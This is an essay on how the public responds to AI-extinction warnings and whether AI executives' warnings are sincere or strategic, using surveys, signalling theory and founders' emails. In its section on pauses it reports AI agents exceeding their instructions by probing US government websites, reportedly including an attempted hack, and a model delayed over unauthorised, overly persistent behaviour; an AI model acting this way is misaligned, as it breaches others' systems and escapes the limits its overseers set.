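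The researchers concluded that trusted outlets were more persuasive, since over 80% of people had some trust in *The Economist* and CNN but only about 58% had any in Fox. The items also differed in length and in who appeared in them, so trust may not be the reason. A bigger weakness is that every group of participants saw a warning. People who answer a question, read an article about extinction and then get the same question again can easily guess how their answer is expected to change.

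The same problem affects a survey taken at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then took part in a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event.

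Audience members twice estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most, by an average of 12 points, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

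The difference between newcomers and experts is plausible, even though the participants had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the end of the world and one of the researchers was trying to persuade them. People who have already heard an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again, so the first wave of warnings in 2023 may have had a better chance of changing opinions than later ones.

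Written warnings seem to affect general attitudes more clearly than belief in any particular danger. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, readers were less positive about AI's effect on society. The researchers calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it hadn't. This figure measures the strength of the evidence that opinion changed, not how much it changed.

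Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, although some of the shift could be due to differences between the testing questions asked before and after. The results were inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, and pointed to little or no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers. So people can read several pages about catastrophe and come away with a lower opinion of AI without clearly adopting the specific fear they read about.

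Most participants in the study read neutral explanations of AI instead. For them, it made little difference whether the text described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", or in mechanical ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that the content of a text matters more than its style.

### When experts' opinions are the argument

Industry leaders often ask the public to worry because knowledgeable people are worried. An informal survey suggests this works poorly. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked people for their p(doom), showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. On average, p(doom) rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Twenty percent of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same.

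The argument from expert opinion did worst, even worse than a dummy argument the researchers had included for comparison, that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

A reader who commented on the results gave a good explanation. The argument used 5% as an example of an expert's estimate of the chance of extinction, but the median respondent had started at 11%. Someone who thinks the chance is 11% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to worry less. Hubinger's "more than 10%" in September 2026 could have reassured some people in the same way, even though it appalled others. The survey was small for a test of eleven arguments, and its organisers called it scrappy, so it is better evidence that citing numbers can backfire than of how often it does.

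The best of these experiments are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), because they were large and had a proper comparison group. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, plus 1,500 people in the UK. They randomly assigned each person to see either nothing or five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: AI's existential risks, its present harms, or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone.

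People who saw the headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a disaster than people who saw no headlines. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the difference was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

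Warnings therefore make people somewhat more worried, at least for a few minutes. How far this explains national opinion depends on how many people see a warning and how long the effect lasts. If an article raises concern by one point out of ten among its readers, and one adult in ten reads it, the national average rises by only a tenth of a point. The rise could be larger if people see repeated warnings or pass them on to friends and colleagues, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

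### From worry to demands for regulation

A person can become more worried about AI without wanting the government to do anything new. In an early experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) found that 58% of Americans who read no message about AI supported developing it, compared with 55% of those who read one sentence that included the possibility of "the end of humanity". A single sentence may be too little to change anyone's mind about policy.

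Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall.

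This method ranks messages against each other, so the bottom theme might still persuade many people on its own. It also records what people think would move them to act, which they may misjudge. But the researchers had reason to hope for a different result, since they are campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously and admit that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like them.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found little sign that the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, both from 2023, had made the public more interested in regulation. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through both, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers think people respond more strongly to a danger they can imagine in their own family. Few people search for "AI regulation" just because they support it, so the search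 data may miss a quieter change in opinion.

### The distraction argument

If warnings about extinction make people worry more about it, they might also make people worry less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi connect this concern to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, which argued that misguided fears about AI could divert resources.

A common objection in 2023 was that warnings about future AI catastrophe distracted people from the harm AI was already causing. Gebru, Bender and their two "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors made this objection in their reply to the pause letter, which warned against focusing on an imagined utopia or apocalypse. A *Nature* editorial asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The computer scientist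 Melanie Mitchell made a similar point. So did Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI, so the objection did not come only from the industry's critics.

Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that society can in theory deal with both, but "in practice, money and attention are finite". He pointed out that the Statement on AI Risk had called reducing the risk of extinction a "priority", a word that implies putting some things ahead of others.

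Critics mostly made this case in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate debates about AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
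2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the philosophers doubted both. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives also had a lot of influence over policy in their industries, and they usually played risks down.

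On whether companies frame the debate around the future, the philosophers cited Google's chief executive, who told employees that the biased output of one of the company's image generators was unacceptable. They also cited a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. Neither example is strong evidence, because the first was a message to staff, and a company could silence its employees and still talk about extinction in public.

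Their main example for politicians was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. That example is now out of date, because California later passed SB 53, which covers the most advanced models. But the state's laws on both kinds of danger still support their broader point that attention to one does not have to take attention away from the other.

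Swoboda and colleagues accepted that there could be some trade-offs. A developer worried about bias might spend its time removing prejudice from training data, which would do little to stop a superintelligence. They concluded that the argument lacked evidence, not that it was false. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

Their reconstruction also attributes a stronger claim to critics than critics need to make. Calo's version assumes only that attention is limited, and doesn't require hype or executives dominating a debate. The disagreement is over whether the supply of attention can grow. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10 articles a month about AI, all on present harms. Extinction then becomes a big story, and the paper publishes 20, of which five are about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 100% to 75%, but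 the number has risen from 10 to 15. A critic could reply that without the extinction story, all 20 would have been about present harms. To settle this, we would need to know how many articles the newspaper would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Testing distraction on the public

An experiment can test whether warnings change what individual readers worry about, because the people who see no headlines show what the others would otherwise have thought. Hoes and Gilardi designed theirs mainly to test this. They asked participants how capable AI was of causing present harms such as bias, false information and job loss, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

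If the distraction argument applied to ordinary readers, those who saw headlines about existential risk should have rated present harms lower. Mostly they did not. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only result in that direction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for multiple tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without that adjustment three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

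The third and largest experiment repeated the question. This time the rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no effect. People in every group, including the one that had just read about the end of humanity, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that an alarming headline makes readers worry less about other problems. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because someone can think biased hiring software is just as likely and harmful as they did yesterday and still spend the evening reading about superintelligence. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news.

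Some people have drawn a stronger conclusion from the study than it supports. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post arguing that fears about AI tend to reinforce one another, says the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems.

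A 2025 survey of Americans is consistent with both of them. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* found that people who agreed that AI posed severe dangers also tended to express concern about bias and privacy. However, many agreed that people should focus on those ethical problems over more speculative harms.

### Lawmakers, funders and editors

Calo's argument was about money and policy, which survey respondents don't control. A person can worry about superintelligence without worrying less about facial recognition, but a legislative committee that spends a day on one can't spend that day on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise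 and regulatory attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around already documented harms.

The evidence on lawmakers is mixed. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a few months later the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples show that many politicians still paid attention to present harms, but not how much more they would have done without the warnings about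 extinction.

Evidence about funders is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a December 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving money and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. That was a year after ChatGPT's launch, and continued funding could still be a shrinking share of a growing total. Calo noted that many people on companies' privacy, security and ethics teams had lost their jobs. He blamed shareholders' dislike of the cost, which could have led to the same cuts without any talk of extinction.

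The warnings seem to have distracted editors the least. Vicsek and colleagues found that leading American newspapers concentrated on AI's current effects, and in Sweden opinion pieces about short-term risks increased the most after ChatGPT's release.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they may end up "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere. Its example is Kenya, where disinformation campaigns had done damage before chatbots could write them.

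## How a sincere warning can be told from a strategic one

Arguments about industry leaders' warnings tend to mix up whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker gains by giving it, and whether it is true.

A dentist who recommends a crown earns a fee. She may sincerely think the tooth will crack without one but have misread the X-ray. A dishonest dentist might recommend one for a tooth he thinks is healthy, and the tooth might crack anyway. The fee is a good reason to get a second opinion, but a patient can't tell from the fee alone whether the dentist is lying or whether the tooth is sound.

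A sincere warning about AI isn't necessarily accurate. Hubinger may have been honest when he put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%, and also badly wrong. An executive who exaggerates the danger to impress investors could turn out to be right. A leader can also believe a warning and use it to market a product, though Public First made people choose between those two explanations.

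People inside AI companies see models that outsiders don't, so their honest fear is some evidence of real danger. If they also profit from sounding afraid, listeners have more reason to check whether the fear is honest. That is hard to check because nobody can observe what an executive believes.

### Cheap talk

Economists and biologists study this problem as *signalling*. A sender knows something that a receiver can't see. The receiver forms a belief about it from what the sender says or does, then responds. The sender can predict the response, so anyone who wants that response has a reason to send the signal, whether or not it is true.

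Here the sender is an AI executive, and the hidden facts are how dangerous the executive thinks AI is and what the executive intends to do about it. The receivers include voters, lawmakers, investors and job applicants. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that a public signal can mean different things to different receivers. A job applicant might take a warning about extinction as evidence that the company is responsible, while an investor might take it as evidence that the product is powerful.

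A statement is *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only an AI executive knows it. The public wants its level of alarm to match the danger. The executive always wants the public's alarm to be 0.1 higher than the danger.

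If the public believed exact figures, the executive would add 0.1 to each. Listeners would learn to subtract 0.1, so the executive would add more, and exact figures would soon be useless. Two vague messages can still work. The executive says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, the executive wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the executive gains nothing by moving the boundary. But if the executive wants 0.25 or more of extra alarm, even these two messages fail, and the public should ignore the executive.

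Cheap talk can be informative if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, but the public doesn't know how far apart those interests are. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) write in *Undermining Mental Proof* that when people have good reason to lie, listeners stop believing even the honest ones. They add that reputation can keep people honest, but it works poorly for warnings about extinction, because nobody can show that a speaker was wrong to say that AI might kill everyone at some unstated time.

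Some warnings do hurt the speaker's interests. Hubinger's estimate was bad publicity for his employer, because it led people to compare the company to an aircraft maker that doesn't know how to make its planes safe. But a company risks almost nothing by saying in general terms that it cares about safety. Rosenstock argues that such statements cannot signal ethical intent unless they reliably go along with ethical behaviour. Even an honest statement may be useless for predicting what the company will do. The people who write a set of AI principles may mean every word, but investors and competitors also influence the company's decisions.

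### When an act is informative

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of informative signals. It explains why an employer might value a degree in a subject the job doesn't require. If studying is much harder for less able people, only able people will find it worth the trouble, so the degree is evidence of ability even if the graduate learned nothing useful.

An act separates people who warn sincerely from those who don't if the sincere would lose less by it than the benefit of being believed, and the insincere would lose more than that benefit.

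Suppose two companies are each considering delaying a product, and the delay would cost each of them $15 million in sales. Being believed is worth $10 million to each. One chief executive fears an accident and values avoiding it at $9 million, which reduces her net cost of delaying to $6 million and leaves her $4 million ahead. The other thinks the product is harmless. He would bear the full $15 million cost and end up $5 million worse off, so he doesn't delay.

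Outsiders can tell from a delay which company is sincere only while *b*, the value of a reputation for caution, is between $6 million and $15 million. If it were $20 million, both companies would delay and outsiders would learn nothing. If it were $5 million, neither would delay. A sincere leader may therefore not send a signal simply because it costs too much. Rosenstock warns that companies may be unable to send expensive signals and still compete successfully.

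Some acts are informative because they are hard to fake. Rosenstock's example is the Thomson's gazelle, which jumps high when it sees a predator. A slow gazelle can't do this well, so the jump is good evidence that the animal would be hard to catch. Bright colours on a poisonous frog are easier to copy, and some harmless frogs have them. Rosenstock also warns that people learn to imitate any signal that others reward. If investors rewarded companies for delaying products, companies would announce delays they had planned anyway.

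*Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. It describes four ways a sender can incur such a loss.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
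| Tying hands | After breaking a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | From the start | Building facilities for testing and evaluation |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can recover some of the cost later | Research into models that people can interpret |

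In a case study on the release of large language models, the report describes how Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. It treats the delay as an installment cost. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in what turned out to be an enormous market, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than a press release. However, outsiders can't easily observe a delay to a product they have never heard of, and must partly take the company's word that the product was ready. Helen Toner, one of the report's writers, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was comparing her own company with a competitor.

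Outsiders can also misjudge how much a company gives up by taking an action. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that companies and governments may think differently about what counts as a sacrifice. An official might see a month's delay as a sacrifice, while the company sees it as a chance to fix bugs.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much more informative an act that requires sacrifice is than a warning. Suppose there are 2,000 industry leaders, and half privately believe that AI is extremely dangerous. We call that half sincere and the other half insincere. Before hearing anything from a leader, we would put the chance that he or she is sincere at 50%.

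Suppose there are 1,000 sincere leaders and 1,000 insincere ones, and that 80% of the sincere leaders and 60% of the insincere ones would issue a public warning. Of the 1,400 leaders who give warnings, 800 are sincere, so the chance that any one of them is sincere is 57%. A warning is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, because most insincere leaders would give one too.

Now suppose 30% of sincere leaders and 3% of insincere ones would do something costly, such as giving up much of their wealth. Of the leaders who gave warnings, 240 sincere ones and 18 insincere ones would do this. The chance that one of these 258 leaders is sincere is 240 out of 258, or 93%.

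| What we know about a leader | Chance that the leader is sincere |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Gave a warning | 57% |
| Gave a warning and did something costly | 93% |
| Gave a warning but did nothing costly | 49% |
| Gave no warning | 33% |

In the example, a leader who warns but sacrifices nothing is about as likely to be sincere as strategic, because most sincere leaders sacrifice nothing either.

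The 93% depends on the assumption that, within each group, sincere and insincere, leaders who warn are as likely to do the costly thing as those who don't. This could easily be wrong, because an insincere leader who warns may have a careful plan for looking responsible that includes some sacrifices. If 10% of the insincere leaders who warned did the costly thing, instead of 3%, the chance of sincerity would fall from 93% to 80%.

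Repeating a warning adds little evidence that a leader is sincere, because someone who gave one insincere warning would find it easy to give nine more. If we treated ten warnings from one leader as ten independent pieces of evidence, we would be about 95% sure that the leader was sincere, which would be too confident.

### Before they had products to sell

If a leader gave the same warning before having a product to advertise, advertising can't have been the original reason for it. Altman passes this test fairly well. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from February 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

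His better-known remark from that year is weaker evidence. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quoted him as saying that AI would probably destroy the world, "but in the meantime, there’ll be great companies". Altman also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. But by the time Galef reported this in June, Altman had already proposed to Musk that they start an AI laboratory.

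Musk had warned even earlier and had spent money on the problem. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on such risks. That was about ten times the annual budget of either of two institutes already working on them. Given Musk's wealth, though, the gift was a much smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for almost anyone else.

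There is less early evidence about Hassabis and Amodei. Hassabis signed the mild open letter of January 2015, but Google already owned DeepMind by then, so he was not a disinterested observer. Amodei was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, before Anthropic existed. The paper concerned accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and did not argue that AI might kill everyone. It is good evidence that he cared about safety early on, but weaker evidence that his later fears were sincere.

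Fashion may also have influenced some of these statements. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI could be a greater danger than nuclear weapons, had become an unexpected bestseller the year before. Altman and Musk were therefore repeating an idea that many people around them were discussing. They may still have believed it, since people mostly get their sincere beliefs about distant dangers from others.

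### Private emails

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the emails between OpenAI's founders that became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. If the founders had expressed worry about AI in public while joking about it in private, these emails might have revealed that.

Industry leaders seem to have been worried in private too. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". In November, he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might threaten humanity.

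In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it might have a 10% chance or more of succeeding within a few years, and feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The catastrophe he feared in these emails was largely the wrong person controlling AI, rather than machines killing everybody. An email to him in The Tech Emails Files, an archive of messages from court cases, includes the line "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", referring to Hassabis.

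OpenAI's founders also thought carefully about how they would sound. Before the announcement in 2015, co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that the messaging mainly needed to appeal to researchers they wanted to hire. Musk wanted the public to "root for us to succeed", and later wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. Altman planned to hold back a letter about regulation until the project was under way.

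OpenAI's founders were also strategic about openness. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right approach for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The public message was incomplete, though not exactly false. Two months later, Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that giving away research might not be the best approach in the longer term, but he left out recruitment.

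These emails are consistent with people being sincerely worried about AI and also wanting to use that worry to build an organisation. But people can write private messages to persuade, too. Altman was writing to Musk, a rich man known to fear AI, and in February 2016 he asked Musk whether he could give $20 million a year for three years. Someone who wanted Musk's money would have had good reason to sound afraid of AI whether he was or not.

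The emails are also a selection that the two sides released during a legal fight. OpenAI published some of them to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. Musk was under oath when he testified in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026), but it would be almost impossible to prove that he had lied about a prediction that vague.

### Pay and resignations

Some of OpenAI's first employees gave up a lot of money to work there. According to a 2016 email from Brockman, it initially offered founding team members $175,000 a year each, plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. One of them had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Because OpenAI was then a non-profit, they could not expect to get rich from its shares.

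In a draft of its launch announcement, OpenAI mentioned the low pay and said it hoped the goal and structure mattered most to "the best in the field". This is close to Spence's idea, since a low salary discourages people who mainly want money. But it doesn't distinguish people who feared AI from those who were excited to build it, and many were probably both. OpenAI also didn't rely on idealism for long. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised it by $100,000.

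Resigning can be a stronger signal of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and doubted that it would handle AGI responsibly. He has said he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back such shares, but his refusal is still strong evidence of what he believed, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

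Most departures are harder to interpret. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 because he thought his research would be "more impactful externally". At least seven OpenAI researchers left for Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025, which does not look like an attempt to slow AI down. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have had less to lose than a founder, but he still gave up a job that many people in his field would want.

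Resignations are mainly evidence about the people who resign. Kokotajlo's sacrifice makes it more likely that he was sincere, but not that Altman was, and Kokotajlo left partly because he no longer trusted Altman. OpenAI's record on safety teams is mixed, and in February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. In CSET's terms, a safety team is an installment cost, which a company can stop funding after the public has noticed the first installment.

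### Delays and pauses

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, a step that safety campaigners had long asked for. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this training on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

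The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* listed reasons why slowing down was expensive for OpenAI: it was preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic was competing intensely with it, and Chinese companies were close behind. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays". Accepting such costs would be some evidence that its warnings were sincere, but outsiders can't easily check the claim.

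The pause was also narrower than it sounded. OpenAI said in a newsletter that it was not pausing all research, training or products for customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Andrew Freedman, head of the safety organisation Fathom, as saying that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. But Axios noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with a voluntary federal review process, so OpenAI may have paused partly to satisfy the government.

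A second pause came in September. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

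Both pauses followed incidents, and a company that didn't believe its own warnings about extinction would still have good reasons to stop after its models broke into other people's computers. It might face lawsuits, new regulations or angry employees, and it would need to repair its security anyway. In terms of Spence's condition, an incident makes pausing less of a sacrifice for every company and increases the benefit of looking careful.

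Suppose that after such an incident, 80% of sincere companies and 50% of insincere ones would pause. If we were 57% sure that a company was sincere after hearing its warning, seeing it pause would make us 68% sure. An act that only 3% of insincere leaders would perform raised that figure to 93%. These percentages are also invented, but with any realistic ones, a pause after an incident would be weaker evidence of sincerity than an unforced pause.

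The pause looks a bit like an apology. Rosenstock describes a mathematical model in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and a player who has cheated can apologise. Apologies help cooperation survive if they require a sacrifice or are hard to fake, and if the players keep meeting. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that a convincing apology acknowledges what happened in detail. OpenAI warned the agencies involved and published reports on other incidents. But the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it.

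OpenAI then delayed a product too, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual conference for software developers the next day, so the delay awkwardly left him with no new model to show. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump that day, and the delay could help OpenAI look responsible. The company could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

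A shortage of computing power may also explain OpenAI's caution. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with too few computers to serve its customers could free some by pausing some of its training, so it would lose less by pausing. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

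OpenAI announced in October that it had resumed training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had tightened security and cut off internet access while training its most advanced models. If OpenAI keeps these restrictions in place over the next few years despite their drawbacks, that will be better evidence of its intentions than a short pause.

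### Executives who did not warn

Most chief executives of large technology companies played down fears of AI, though you might expect them all to stoke those fears if frightening people were an easy way for AI companies to make money. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an all-powerful AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave. In an email in the OpenAI archive, a journalist quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook as calling fears of AI "farfetched" in 2016.

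Huang is the most telling case because he profits from the growth of almost every AI company. If talk of extinction reliably increased demand for AI, he would have had as much reason as anyone to encourage it. He has not, which counts against the idea that everyone in the industry warns of extinction for profit.

Warnings may still have helped *some* companies. A new laboratory needs to persuade talented researchers to leave good jobs, and a great danger is a good reason to join. An established company already has staff and customers, and may worry more about frightening them. Altman's public tone became more cheerful as his company grew. In a November 2023 interview he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. He may have become more optimistic or had more customers to reassure.

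Reassurances, like warnings, are easy to give whether or not the speaker believes them. Rosenstock recalls how tobacco and oil companies exaggerated scientific uncertainty to avoid regulation. A chief executive who calls AI harmless might be doing the same, so listeners shouldn't treat such reassurances as neutral evidence against other executives' warnings.

A leader who doesn't warn about AI may still believe it is dangerous. Musk said in court that OpenAI grew out of an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. If that account is accurate, Page may have doubted that humans would stay in control, but minded the prospect less than Musk did.

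### Why they kept building

To many people, the most obvious evidence that the leaders were insincere is that they kept building AI. They reason that someone who sincerely believed a machine might kill everyone, including his own children, would surely stop building it. The objection is reasonable because we normally judge beliefs by behaviour. If a man says a bridge is about to collapse and then drives his family across it, he probably doesn't believe what he says.

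The leaders reply that if they stopped, others would build AI anyway. Altman gave this reason privately in 2015, before he had a company to defend, and Amodei gave it publicly in 2026, when he called stopping "fundamentally untenable". If they are right, a worried person might do more good by building AI carefully than by leaving it to people who don't worry.

Suppose a leader thinks that careless companies will otherwise build superintelligence first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks the chance would be 15% if her own careful company led the field, but joining would also make everyone else hurry. If the hurry adds three percentage points of risk, joining lowers the total from 20% to 18%. If it adds eight points, joining raises the total to 23%. She could sincerely fear extinction and still decide to build AI, but whether she is right depends on numbers nobody can measure. She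 will also find it easy to believe estimates that justify keeping an interesting and well-paid job.

Competition can keep AI companies from slowing down even if they would all prefer to. Rosenstock cites an argument by Amanda Askell and colleagues that AI developers face a *prisoner's dilemma* if responsible development costs more than irresponsible development. They all do better if everyone is careful than if no one is, but each does better by cutting corners, whatever the others do.

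A leader in this position should want to slow down if competitors do too. Siddiqui reported that Altman told staff in September 2026 that he was interested in coordinating a voluntary pause with other leading laboratories. A sincere leader would propose this, but an insincere one could safely do the same if they expected competitors to refuse. It would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if OpenAI agreed to terms and let outsiders check that it kept them.

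All AI executives build AI, so this also can't show whose warnings are sincere. People who feared AI and decided not to build it became academics or campaigners, or resigned. Because they don't run AI companies, people overlook them when asking why the worried executives didn't stop.

The leaders' reply has a different weakness, because acting on it can help make it true. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google would not be the first to build advanced AI, and people who left OpenAI later founded Anthropic and xAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor and so another reason to hurry. Altman's 2015 email is good evidence that he really thought AI was inevitable, but he then did a great deal to bring it about.

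## The argument that the warnings were marketing

Some people think industry leaders warned that AI might kill everyone, even as they kept building it, because the warnings helped to sell it. Their argument has three steps.

1. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. A company whose product seems powerful finds it easier to attract investors, customers and staff.
3. Leaders of AI companies gave their warnings for that reason.

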